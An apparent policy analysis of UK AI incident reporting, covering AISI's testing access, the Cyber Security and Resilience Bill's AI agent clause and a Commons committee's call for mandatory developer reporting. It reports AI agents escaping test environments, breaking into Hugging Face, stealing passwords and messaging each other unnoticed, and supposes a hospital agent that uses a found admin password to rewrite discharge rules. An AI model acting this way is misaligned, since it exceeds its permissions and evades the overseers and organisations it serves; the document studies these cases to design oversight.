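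On the factual part of her question, developers had no general duty to report AI incidents. It is less clear whether ministers consider this adequate. According to IT Pro, Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism". Narayan was discussing whether to compel developers to submit models for testing. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the BIST Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

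### Where AISI gets its information

Most of what AISI knows about frontier models comes from testing them. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament, it had tested over 30 models by October 2025, before or after release, in what Narayan called "voluntary collaboration" with developers. The government usually refuses to say which models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied, also on Parallel Parliament, that the government did not give a running commentary. The following month, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, cited commercial and security reasons.

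The policy has exceptions. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson announced that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Such exceptions make it hard for Parliament to judge how good AISI's access is, because Parliament hears about the tests that a company or the government wants to publicise.

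Testing before release would also have been a poor way to learn about the Hugging Face incident. One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing by AISI would not have covered it. AISI can find through testing that a model is able to break into a network, but only the developer knows whether it has done so.

AISI also sponsors the AI Risk Observatory, which analyses what British public companies write about AI in their annual reports. The first version covers 9,821 reports published by 1,362 companies since 2020, according to Whittaker's *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?*. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 3% in 2020 to 67% in the first part of 2026, but the descriptions became more generic. Only seven reports, about one in 1,400, disclosed an actual harm from AI.

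Seven is an implausibly low count of the times AI harmed these companies or their customers. Companies write annual reports for investors, and a small or embarrassing failure may not seem worth including. The reports also appear late, so a company with a December year end would probably not disclose a July 2026 incident in this form until the following spring. The observatory concentrates on critical infrastructure, but some of those sectors, such as civil nuclear power, have few public companies. It is a reasonable source for learning which AI suppliers companies depend on and what worries their boards, but it is of little use for finding incidents.

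CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI also funds, is much faster but collects little from inside AI companies. For that information, AISI relies on what developers choose to tell it. Narayan told Parliament in March that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing", according to Parallel Parliament. In such a working relationship, a developer may report one incident and not another without AISI knowing.

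The NCSC seems to hear more from victims. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An organisation under attack has a good reason to call the NCSC, which may be able to help. A developer whose agent caused the attack has less to gain from calling AISI, and may risk a lawsuit by doing so.

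### AISI as the holder of incident reports

AISI's technical ability is the best reason to give it the reports. After its own incident, its staff reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs using automated searches and expert analysis, and worked out how some agents had picked up accounts and instructions left by another. A sector regulator would struggle to do this with a developer's logs. AISI also knows the models. It had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out long cyber operations, and OpenAI cited the results in its account of the Hugging Face break-in.

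Developers trust AISI enough to let it switch off some of their models' safety filters for testing. In June a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. A company that trusts AISI may be willing to phone it about a strange result before knowing whether the result is important, but would probably hesitate longer before phoning a body that could fine it.

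But AISI's access to models depends on the developers and the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that AISI might not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported on 11 October that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Goodwill among the developers' staff may therefore not be enough, because the US government can also cut off access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain model access among the gaps in UK policy.

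AISI would most need powers when a developer was unwilling to cooperate. If a company reported an incident but refused to hand over the logs, AISI could only ask again or threaten to publish its concerns, and a threat would put at risk the access it needs for its other work. Because AISI depends on developers for models to test, it may find it awkward to press them about their failures, even if nobody intends to be lenient. AISI did name both developers' models in its own incident report, so it is at least willing to publish facts they might not welcome.

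If AISI had been the national recipient of AI incident reports in July, it would have had to report its own incident to itself and judge whether its test was reckless by the same standard as OpenAI's. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two were still working out the scope when AISI announced it. An independent review is a sensible response to a single incident, but a permanent arrangement would need someone else to receive AISI's reports and decide whether to investigate. The NCSC could perhaps do this for cyber incidents, although it also helped AISI redesign its tests.

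In July 2026 Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, AISI took almost two months to respond, and then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) announced that the new inquiry would cover companies' processes for reporting incidents. A slow reply to a committee is a fairly minor failing for a research institute, but it would be more serious for a body holding confidential reports that MPs could not see.

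### Whether a duty would make developers less open

A legal duty to report incidents could reduce the cooperation AISI gets now. If any conversation with AISI might reveal a reportable incident, a developer's lawyers would want to approve what its engineers said. The engineers would probably then mention fewer of the odd results that turn out to be early warnings. Companies might also report only what the law required. OpenAI and AISI both published lessons for others, which a short official notice would not need to include.

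The events of September weaken this argument, since AISI came close to losing access to new models even though developers had no duty to report incidents. A duty could also be fairly narrow. Developers could be required to state what happened, which model was involved and who could be affected, with the rest left to voluntary discussion, much as CSET proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reports. The government could send the compulsory reports to another body and let AISI advise on them, so that AISI's staff would not have to enforce the duty.

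A common rule would also be fairer to companies that disclose incidents. OpenAI received weeks of bad publicity after it admitted responsibility for the break-in. A competitor that discovered something similar and said nothing would have looked safer. If every frontier developer had to report incidents, a report would be less of an admission of unusual carelessness.

These replies are more convincing for serious incidents than for near misses. A developer that finds out its agents broke into another company can hardly claim to be unaware of an incident. But an outage like the one on 4 July can pass as an ordinary engineering problem, and a regulator might never learn enough to challenge that description. Reports of such events depend on engineers recognising them and feeling able to mention them. A duty that covered near misses would therefore need to protect the people who report them, perhaps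 by limiting how their reports can be used in enforcement.

So far the government has mostly asked developers to be open. On 30 November Burnham proposed four international guardrails for AI, including that developers should be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He hopes to include the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

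Byrne asked Burnham whether the developers would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly, and that some people in the industry were worried about the pace of development and thought intervention was needed. If he is right, a modest reporting duty seems unlikely to drive them away.

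## The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Burnham has asked developers to be "quick to report incidents", but no law requires them to be. The nearest thing to such a law is a clause on AI agents that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026. The Bill updates the network and information systems (NIS) regime, the UK's cyber security and incident reporting rules for organisations such as hospitals and power companies. A week before tabling the clause, ministers promised to look at how the regime could help with identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

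### Which organisations the NIS regime covers

The regime began in 2018, when the UK still had to follow an EU directive on cyber security. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* lists the sectors the regime covers as drinking water, transport, energy, health, digital infrastructure and some digital services. Size thresholds keep most small organisations out. A water company, for example, is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people.

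The Bill adds several kinds of organisation, including critical suppliers and the companies that control smart electrical appliances, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

| Organisation | Example | Position under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Large power and water companies, NHS trusts | Already covered |
| Digital services | Cloud computing, online marketplaces, search engines | Already covered |
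| Managed service providers | A company that runs another organisation's IT | Joins if medium or large |
| Data centres | A site that houses other companies' servers | Joins above a size threshold |
| Load controllers | A company that remotely controls when electric cars charge | Joins if it controls at least 300 megawatts |
| Critical suppliers | A company that provides diagnostic tests to the NHS | Joins if a regulator designates it |

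The Bill has no separate category for frontier AI developers. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, depending on how the ICO reads the definition. A regulator might also designate it as a critical supplier.

Each sector has its own regulator. The health department covers NHS trusts in England, the energy department and Ofgem share responsibility for electricity, and the ICO covers digital services. Under the 2018 rules, an organisation has 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects its service. The Bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 requires a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with a copy of each to the NCSC. Press reports of later amendments mention changes to what organisations must report, but none to these deadlines.

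The Bill also widens the definition of an incident. The 2018 rules cover events that have harmed the security of a computer system, while the Bill also includes events "capable of having" such an effect. In August 2026 Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing this to "likely to have", according to an amendment list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Her wording would have excluded events that could cause harm but were unlikely to.

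Ministers instead widened the range of data compromises that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report, as MLex described in *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block under proposed* (2026).

The Bill therefore already covers some near misses. If an intruder spent a month inside a water company's network without touching the pumps, the company might well have to report the intrusion. But an incident must have, or be likely to have, a significant impact, and the tests for significance mostly concern size.

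### Why a new kind of AI failure might not count

An organisation judges whether an incident is significant mainly by how much it disrupts the service, how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, criticised these tests in written evidence to the House of Commons committee examining the Bill. It accepted that the tests had worked for conventional software, but argued that an unfamiliar failure in a machine learning system is a warning even if the damage is small, because nobody wrote the behaviour into the system or can easily predict where it will appear next.

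If an AI system at a water company fails in an unusual way and interrupts the supply to a few streets for an hour, the company might not have to report it. If it did, it would report which streets lost water and for how long, and the regulator might never learn that an AI model was responsible. A second company using the same model could then have the same failure on a much larger scale.

The threshold for load controllers is 300 megawatts, roughly the demand of 43,000 home car chargers running at 7 kilowatts each. Because it applies to each company's size, it can miss a fault that several companies share. If four companies each controlled 250 megawatts and used the same AI agent to decide when cars charge, none would reach the threshold, but a fault in the agent could switch 1,000 megawatts on or off at once, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The regulator could bring the companies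 into the regime individually, but it would first need to know that they shared an agent.

PauseAI also objected that the Bill did not require anyone to share incident reports with AISI. The Bill lets regulated organisations, their regulators and the NCSC exchange information, but AISI would depend on voluntary disclosure and public reports to learn how AI was failing in critical infrastructure. PauseAI doubted that this was enough, and cited Google DeepMind's failure to give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

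It proposed counting an incident as significant if it involved a type of machine learning failure not previously seen in the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. Reports would have to describe the AI systems involved. The NCSC would then have 72 hours to pass the relevant technical details to AISI, which could look for patterns and warn other sectors.

The weak point is that a hospital's security staff may not know whether a failure is new to their sector. PauseAI expected regulators to keep a shared register of known failures, and wanted organisations to report when in doubt. The register would take time to build, so nearly every AI failure would look new in the first year or two. A question on the form about whether AI was involved would be easier to answer, but it would apply only to incidents that organisations already had to report.

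On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment in committee that copied PauseAI's test for new failures word for word, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Under the amendment, a near miss could have counted as significant because of what it revealed about the technology.

PauseAI thought the most important gap in the Bill was that it did not require organisations to be able to disable an AI system quickly or to have a fallback when they did. It warned that an organisation without a fallback might keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout. The lack of a fallback could also undermine a separate power in the Bill, which lets ministers direct regulated organisations to act against live or imminent threats to national security. A minister could order a hospital to switch off an agent, but the hospital might be unable to admit patients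 without it.

PauseAI also wanted ministers to report on the Act at least every two years, instead of every five as the Bill required. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, so it could double seven times in five years.

### How ministers changed course

Narayan defended the Bill's narrow scope at its second reading in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, he told MPs that the regime had always focused on essential services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life, and that "for that reason, the scope of the Bill is tight". He said that other businesses should also protect themselves, but that the government most needed assurance about essential services.

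In a debate on 14 July, parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). A week later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An amendment list published in August included a proposal to make regulated AI services prove that they could not carry out or support attacks on critical infrastructure. That would have been a demanding standard, because it is very hard to prove that a general-purpose model can never help an attacker.

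Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime against both AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI systems. He gave three examples of what it might do:

- find ways to identify near misses and have organisations report them
- reduce AI risks that spread across organisations
- make sure that AI incidents are properly understood, so that others can learn from them

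This was a commitment to consider changes, and Narayan said ministers would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The Cabinet Office said the same day that the purpose was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It defined loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week later, and the House of Lords agreed to it on 26 October. On 3 November the government updated a factsheet on its planned measures for resilience against AI agents. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

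The Bill does not appear to have received Royal Assent, the formal approval that makes a bill an Act, by early December. On 28 November, Business Quarter still described it as progressing through Parliament. If MPs accepted all the Lords' changes, only Royal Assent remains; otherwise, the Bill must return to the Lords, and both Houses must agree on the text. MPs were unlikely to remove the agent clause, because ministers proposed it and have a majority in the Commons.

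### What the clause lets ministers do

The clause applies to the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, whereas the triggers in the rest of the regime depend on what happens to a service. If an agent exceeded its limits and changed a hospital's settings, the clause would apply even if a technician reversed the changes before any patient was affected.

Oversight and control can fail separately. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing, although the company could have switched them off at any time. AISI took three days to notice what its test agents were doing on the internet, but stopped them within an hour of the alarm. If regulators waited for a complete loss of control, they would hear about many of these cases too late.

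The wording could also discourage organisations from monitoring their agents. An organisation that never monitored its agent might argue that it could not lose oversight it never had, while a more careful one would have to report every gap in its logs. Ministers could avoid this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by treating an agent's breach of its permissions as evidence that oversight had failed.

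Some serious AI incidents would probably not qualify under the clause. If an agent attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions, nobody has lost control of the agent. The hospital would have to report the attack under the ordinary NIS rules if the effects were significant. A biased recruitment tool would not qualify either, since it can discriminate while working as its owner set it up.

The clause leaves important terms to regulations, so it will have little practical effect until ministers write those regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that new regulations and a consultation with industry would follow the amendment. Ministers must consult before making the regulations, and Parliament must vote on them. It can normally approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them, and it very rarely rejects them.

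A reporting duty may therefore not take effect for some time. The three finance regulators allowed 27 months between starting their consultation on incident reporting and bringing the new rules into force. Ministers could move faster for AI agents, but the technology changes considerably in 27 months.

The powers behind the regulations could be strong. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would be largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company or examine its systems. They could also make developers run their own tests, and impose sanctions on any that refused. An inspector might then obtain the kind of logs that OpenAI did not give Casar, depending on which companies the regulations covered and who carried out the inspections. AISI has the technical skill but has never been a regulator, while the health department and Ofgem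 are regulators with much less experience of frontier models.

The Bill's existing penalties give some idea of how seriously companies might take the duty. As introduced, the Bill lets NIS regulators fine an organisation up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches. For a large developer, 4% of turnover would be far more than £17 million. Even a modest fine on an NHS trust would take money from patient care, so regulators would probably prefer to order improvements there.

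### Warning those affected and informing the government

Regulations could require a company to warn the organisations an incident affects, to inform the government, or both. The Bill already separates these duties for cyber incidents. Business Quarter explained that technology providers would have to notify customers of significant incidents as well as report to their regulator.

A warning lets the recipient protect itself. For example, if a hospital learns which passwords an agent has stolen, staff can cancel them. The warning has to arrive quickly, but it can be short because the hospital doesn't need to know what went wrong inside the model. A report to the government can contain more technical detail and helps officials find out whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

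OpenAI's conduct in July shows why a duty to warn those affected would not be enough for the government to learn what was happening. OpenAI told the software supplier about the flaw behind the 4 July outage and later promised to contact the owners of the other accounts. Such a duty would have required little more, and neither step required OpenAI to tell any official.

A duty to report to the government would also cover cases that a duty to warn victims would not. A company can't warn victims it hasn't identified, but it can tell the government that an agent escaped and that it doesn't yet know where the agent went. The NCSC could then ask possible victims to check their systems. A near miss may have no victims to warn, so a report to the government would be the only way for anyone outside the company to learn of it.

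After receiving a report, the government might want to warn other countries. Alongside the AI clause, ministers restricted the sharing of information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. The alliance includes the United States and Australia, home to the best-known victims of the summer's incidents. The restriction would exclude Japan and South Korea, where an escaped agent could do just as much harm.

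### An agent that fails at a hospital

Suppose an English NHS trust uses an AI agent to assign beds and arrange discharges. The trust tells the agent to free 40 beds by morning. The agent can find only 31 patients who are ready to leave, so it searches the network for another way to meet its target. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to log in to the patient record system and changes the rules for when a patient counts as fit for discharge. Other software that depends on those rules stops working, and staff can't book operations or scans for six hours.

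The incident disrupted an essential service for many patients, so under the Bill's ordinary rules the trust would probably have to send a first notice to the health department within 24 hours and a full report within 72, with copies to the NCSC. The trust would also have to consider whether the agent's access to patient records was a data breach that it must report to the ICO.

The health department would learn that the booking system had failed and might learn that an AI agent was responsible. It could then tell the trust to restrict the agent's access. But if the trust bought the agent from a software company that uses an American developer's model, the report might name only the software company. Someone would also need to warn the 20 or 30 other trusts that use the same agent.

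The new clause would matter most if a technician noticed the changed rules after four minutes and restored them, with no patient affected and no operation cancelled. The trust could reasonably conclude that the incident was not significant, but regulations under the clause could still require a report because the agent had exceeded its permissions. The regulations could also require the trust to name the underlying model and keep the agent's logs. Officials could then warn other hospitals before an agent did the same thing at one with fewer staff on duty.

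A similar failure at an energy supplier might be even harder to notice. An agent that controls electric car charging could override a limit to save customers money, and the grid might absorb the extra demand without a power cut. The company would see satisfied customers and lower bills, and would not know it had anything to report unless somebody compared the agent's actions with its instructions.

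Regulations therefore need to specify how closely an organisation must watch its agents and set a threshold that excludes trivial mistakes. If a hospital had to report every time an agent opened the wrong folder, staff would soon treat reporting as a nuisance and officials would struggle to find the serious cases. It might be reasonable to start by requiring reports only when an agent gets around a security control or acts outside its permissions on a live system.

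### An agent that escapes from a developer

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model. Several agents leave the test environment, steal passwords from a software company in Manchester and use the company's computers to continue their work. The developer discovers this two days later. It has lost control of AI agents, but it may have no duty to tell the British government.

The difficulty is the connection to the NIS regime, because the developer is not a hospital or a power company and no essential service depends on an unreleased model. The company in Manchester may also be too small to fall under the rules. If it is a larger managed service provider, it would have to report the break-in once it noticed, but it might know only that someone had used stolen passwords.

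Smith argued that developers could be designated critical suppliers under the Bill if an energy company or data centre used their models, including models built on open-weight ones. As introduced, the Bill lets a regulator designate a company only if it supplies a regulated organisation directly, and if a failure could disrupt the service and would probably significantly affect the economy or daily life. The developer of a model that controls part of the electricity grid might qualify, but a developer probably would not if the grid company only used its chatbot to help write letters, or had downloaded its model for free.

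Designation alone might not be enough. PauseAI UK pointed out that the Bill let regulators designate critical suppliers but gave those suppliers no baseline duties, which later regulations would have to add. Those regulations might also cover only the systems a developer uses to supply the regulated customer, which could exclude a separate research network where the developer tests new models.

To cover this case, ministers would have to base the regulations on the agent's behaviour and the developer's ability to stop it, whether or not an essential service was involved. It is doubtful whether a clause in a Bill about network and information systems can support such a wide duty. The Cabinet Office presented the October measures as protection for essential services, and a court might interpret regulations made under the clause with that purpose in mind.

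The summer's agent incidents all arose in testing or development, so a regime confined to essential services would apply least clearly to the kind of incident that led ministers to propose it. It would still become more useful as hospitals and utilities gave agents more access to their systems, which Narayan's October statement suggests he expects.

### Scrutiny and foreign companies

Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it in either House. Peers had a week to read the amendment before agreeing to it. The Commons committee had considered the Bill's ordinary reporting rules in detail and invited written evidence on them, but the agent clause came too late for either. MPs had another opportunity to examine it on 24 November, although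 they usually have limited time to debate Lords amendments.

The government replies that the detail will receive its own consultation and vote. That is reasonable for technical definitions, which may need to change as agents do, but less satisfactory for basic choices, such as whether a developer with no British customers must report to a British regulator. MPs would have to accept or reject the whole package, and might accept rules for developers that they disliked in order to keep useful rules for hospitals.

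Smith's other main concern was that the government would gain powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, even though Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. If companies expected inspections and fines, they might release more models late or not at all. British organisations would then have to wait for the tools they need to find weaknesses in their software.

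The 7% figure predates the clause, so it can't show what effect the clause will have. A duty to report incidents would also be unlikely to delay a release much, since it applies only after something has gone wrong. Compulsory testing before release would be more likely to cause delays. Ministers could separate the two and introduce the reporting duty first.

The NIS regime already applies to some foreign companies. A cloud provider based abroad that offers services in the UK must comply and appoint a UK representative. The largest American developers have offices in London, which gives a regulator someone to contact and possibly assets to pursue. Enforcement against a company with no British presence would be much harder, and blocking its model might hurt British users more than the company.

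Narayan answered in October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. He was speaking about AI policy in general and did not explain how a regulator would enforce the rules abroad.

### Whether the scope is too narrow

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wanted the Bill to go further, and on 16 November it urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee was concerned mainly with attacks by countries such as Russia and China, but its point about resources also applies to AI agents. A regulator that receives an agent's logs needs someone who can understand them, and a dozen regulators would be competing for the same few experts.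 Sharing a team, perhaps at AISI, would probably be cheaper.

The threat to life that Narayan cited in January is a good reason to begin with hospitals and power companies, but a weaker reason to leave out most developers, because many hospitals can use the same model at once. The regime also excludes most of the public sector, apart from organisations such as NHS trusts that provide an essential service. If an agent entered a government department's computers, as one did with Australia's Medicare portal, it is unclear whether the Bill would require either the department or the developer to report it.

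The clause could still give the government its first compulsory reports of AI near misses, if ministers write the regulations broadly enough. Those reports would come mainly from deployers. A developer might not have to report that its agents were leaving messages for each other or had caused an outage, even if it was the first to find out.

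## Mandatory reporting by frontier developers: the Commons committee's 2026 proposal

Reporting rules based on essential services might not cover a California developer whose unreleased agents break into a small British company. A duty on frontier developers would cover that case more directly. On 18 November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. Ministers had promised a law for these developers two years earlier but never introduced it.

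### The frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That July, in the King's Speech setting out its plans for new laws, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

The government planned to consult before introducing a bill. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the consultation had reportedly slipped into 2026. The witness expected a very narrow bill, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm when any bill would appear, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

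By April 2026 ministers were defending a different approach. An MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the UK wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to gather evidence for government decisions. That wording allows an exception for frontier models, but Narayan did not promise one. No bill had appeared by early December.

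The government's public plans for the bill do not seem to have included incident reporting. It never published a draft, and its descriptions of the bill concerned which companies and models it would cover. In September 2025, as Whittaker described, CLTR was still asking ministers to include a duty to report serious incidents, which suggests they had not yet agreed to one. If the bill had covered only future models, a reporting duty might also have missed incidents involving models already in use.

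### What the committee found missing

The Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has 11 MPs from three parties. *Guardrails for growth* is the first report from its long-term inquiry into AI. The committee admired AISI's work but worried about how much of it depended on voluntary cooperation. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may still withhold a new model from AISI before release, not report an incident, or carry on when AISI thinks a risk is greater than they do.

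Several of the other gaps would make incident reports less useful. The committee found no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, so developers' staff would struggle to decide which incidents were serious. It also found insufficient controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release. A reporting duty that began only when a model went on sale would not have covered any of the summer's agent incidents.

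Officials would then have to decide whether to believe the company's report. The committee noted the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and an incident report is partly a safety claim because the company explains what went wrong and why it won't happen again. Officials would also lack the power to restrict or halt the model if the report alarmed them.

The committee wanted the government to decide which risks society should accept, with Parliament holding it to account. A government definition would be harder for developers to narrow than Ortega's test, which depends on their own claims. But the definition would have to be general enough to fit every company's models, and ministers would need to update it as the models improved.

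The committee's summary does not specify which incidents developers should report, how quickly or to whom. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and talent on which AISI relies. That would be easier if another body enforced the duty, but the summary does not name one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had argued for a similar division of roles when ministers were planning their bill. It recommended making AISI an independent technical body that would support outside assessments of developers' safety practices but not regulate them.

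The committee also thought the UK might need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A duty to prevent harm would work better alongside a duty to report. Workplace safety law already requires employers both to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable and to report serious injuries under RIDDOR. Without the reports, an inspector might find out about a breach of the first duty only after a worker complained or a newspaper ran the story. An AI regulator without incident reports would have much the same problem.

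The committee asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. For incident reporting, ministers would have to decide whether a developer that reported an escaped agent under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill must report it again under a new AI law. The finance regulators solved a similar problem with a single form.

A British duty would also have limited reach. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, which the committee described as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Chinese companies in particular are releasing more open-weight models, and the organisations using these models, or the victims, would have to report any incidents.

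### The incidents MPs had in mind

Two months earlier, on 22 September, the committee had given a clearer idea of what it meant by an incident when it published letters inviting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes a possible question about whether the firms accepted mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, and gives four examples of these. The table adds an illustration of each and a problem that a legal definition would have to solve.

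| Committee's example | Illustration | Problem for a legal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | A model tells staff that it ran a safety check it had skipped | Researchers deliberately provoke deception in many tests |
| Safeguards being circumvented | OpenAI's agents get out of their test environment | Chatbot users try to get round safety filters every day |
| Unauthorised replication | An agent copies itself to a server outside the company | The developer may not know that the copy exists |
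| Evidence that human control may be failing | Agents leave each other messages for weeks before staff understand why | Engineers may disagree about what counts as evidence |

None of these examples requires anyone to have been harmed, so the committee evidently had near misses in mind too. The examples concern the model's behaviour, whereas most existing British reporting duties depend on the damage or the type of product. OpenAI's July outage might have qualified under the last example, because agents had been communicating in ways their developer had not intended.

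But a large developer could generate thousands of events a week that fit the first two descriptions. Most would be of little interest, such as a model lying in an experiment designed to test whether it will. A workable rule could exclude behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, provided the effects stayed inside the test. AISI's own July incident would still count because its effects reached outsiders.

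### The evidence of 13 October

The hearing had three panels, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all of whom now work outside the big AI companies. The second consisted of Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. The third consisted of Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant; and Alexandra Jones from the business department.

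A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high" risks, and mentioned an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). An estimate like this would be useful to a government, but no incident reporting regime would collect it, because no incident has occurred. Officials could hear about it only if they asked the company for its risk assessments or an employee told them.

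The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the former employees' evidence to the four companies immediately, but its account of the day does not give each firm's answer on mandatory reporting. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed for safety, so the companies evidently did not present a common position on regulation. They may have disagreed about whether to have binding rules at all, or only about what the rules should contain.

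In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reporting serious incidents. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to report such incidents. The three signatories would therefore find it awkward to oppose a British reporting duty in principle, though they could still object to its deadlines, its definition of an incident or having to report to several governments.

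AISI was on the same panel as the officials responsible for policy, and Byrne's summary does not separate AISI's evidence from theirs. Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act. The day before, ministers had promised to look at near misses in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. By then the government was fairly close to a rule for AI agents in essential services, but it had no settled policy on the companies that build the underlying models.

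### What developers must already report abroad

A British duty would not be the first for these companies. Under a California law called SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. They have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for four other kinds of incident:

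- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a catastrophic risk that has become a reality
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

Large developers must also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The office could then learn of concerns like the 5% estimate before an incident occurred, provided the developers included them in the assessments.

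The EU code gives signatories between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must cover the sequence of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause.

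Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news stories, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to contact them. Ortega left open how hard developers should have to look, and these requirements are a reasonable partial answer. They would have been less helpful in July, when OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face and no outsider yet knew whose agents they were. To catch an incident like that, a developer needs to monitor its own systems.

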